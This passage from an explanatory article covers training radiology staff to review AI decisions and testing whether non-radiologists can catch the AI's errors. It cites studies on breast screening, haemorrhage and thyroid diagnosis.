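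Experienced staff also need to learn how a new tool behaves. Before the London study, the software's vendor showed readers 100 cases with the AI's decision, the correct answer and the location of any cancer. Arbitrators still overruled many of the AI's correct recommendations, so a short introduction may not be enough. A department could hold a monthly meeting on cases where the AI or the reviewer was wrong, using biopsy results so that staff don't mistake the software's errors for correct answers.

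### Whether other staff can check the work

Some of the checking doesn't require a radiologist. Radiographers mainly operate the scanners, but some in the UK train to interpret images. Four of the 22 readers in the London study were consultant radiographers, and the national screening programme had accredited all 22. Their inclusion shows that the programme trusts suitably trained radiographers with the task, but not how they compare with radiologists.

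AI can also help less specialised doctors perform closer to the level of specialists. In *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, doctors judged whether a brain haemorrhage had come from malformed blood vessels. Doctors from outside radiology who used AI performed about as well as radiologists who didn't. This could help a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night.

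Other results show that expertise still matters. AuntMinnie describes a study by Schramm and colleagues in which 12 doctors interpreted brain MRI scans with a language model that relied on their descriptions. Inexperienced doctors gained the most, but the model was more accurate when experienced doctors described the scan. Practice alone may not close the gap. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, trainee radiologists raised their accuracy from 69.9% to 74.2% by studying 3,000 cases, while doctors from other departments who studied the same cases didn't improve significantly and finished at 64.4%.

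Someone can be accurate when using AI without being good at catching its errors. If software is right on 90% of scans, a doctor who always accepts its answer will also be right on 90%, but will never catch an error. A hospital that wants generalists or radiographers to check AI should therefore test them on cases the AI got wrong. It can give everyone the same planted errors and compare each group's catch rate with that of the radiologists who do the job now.
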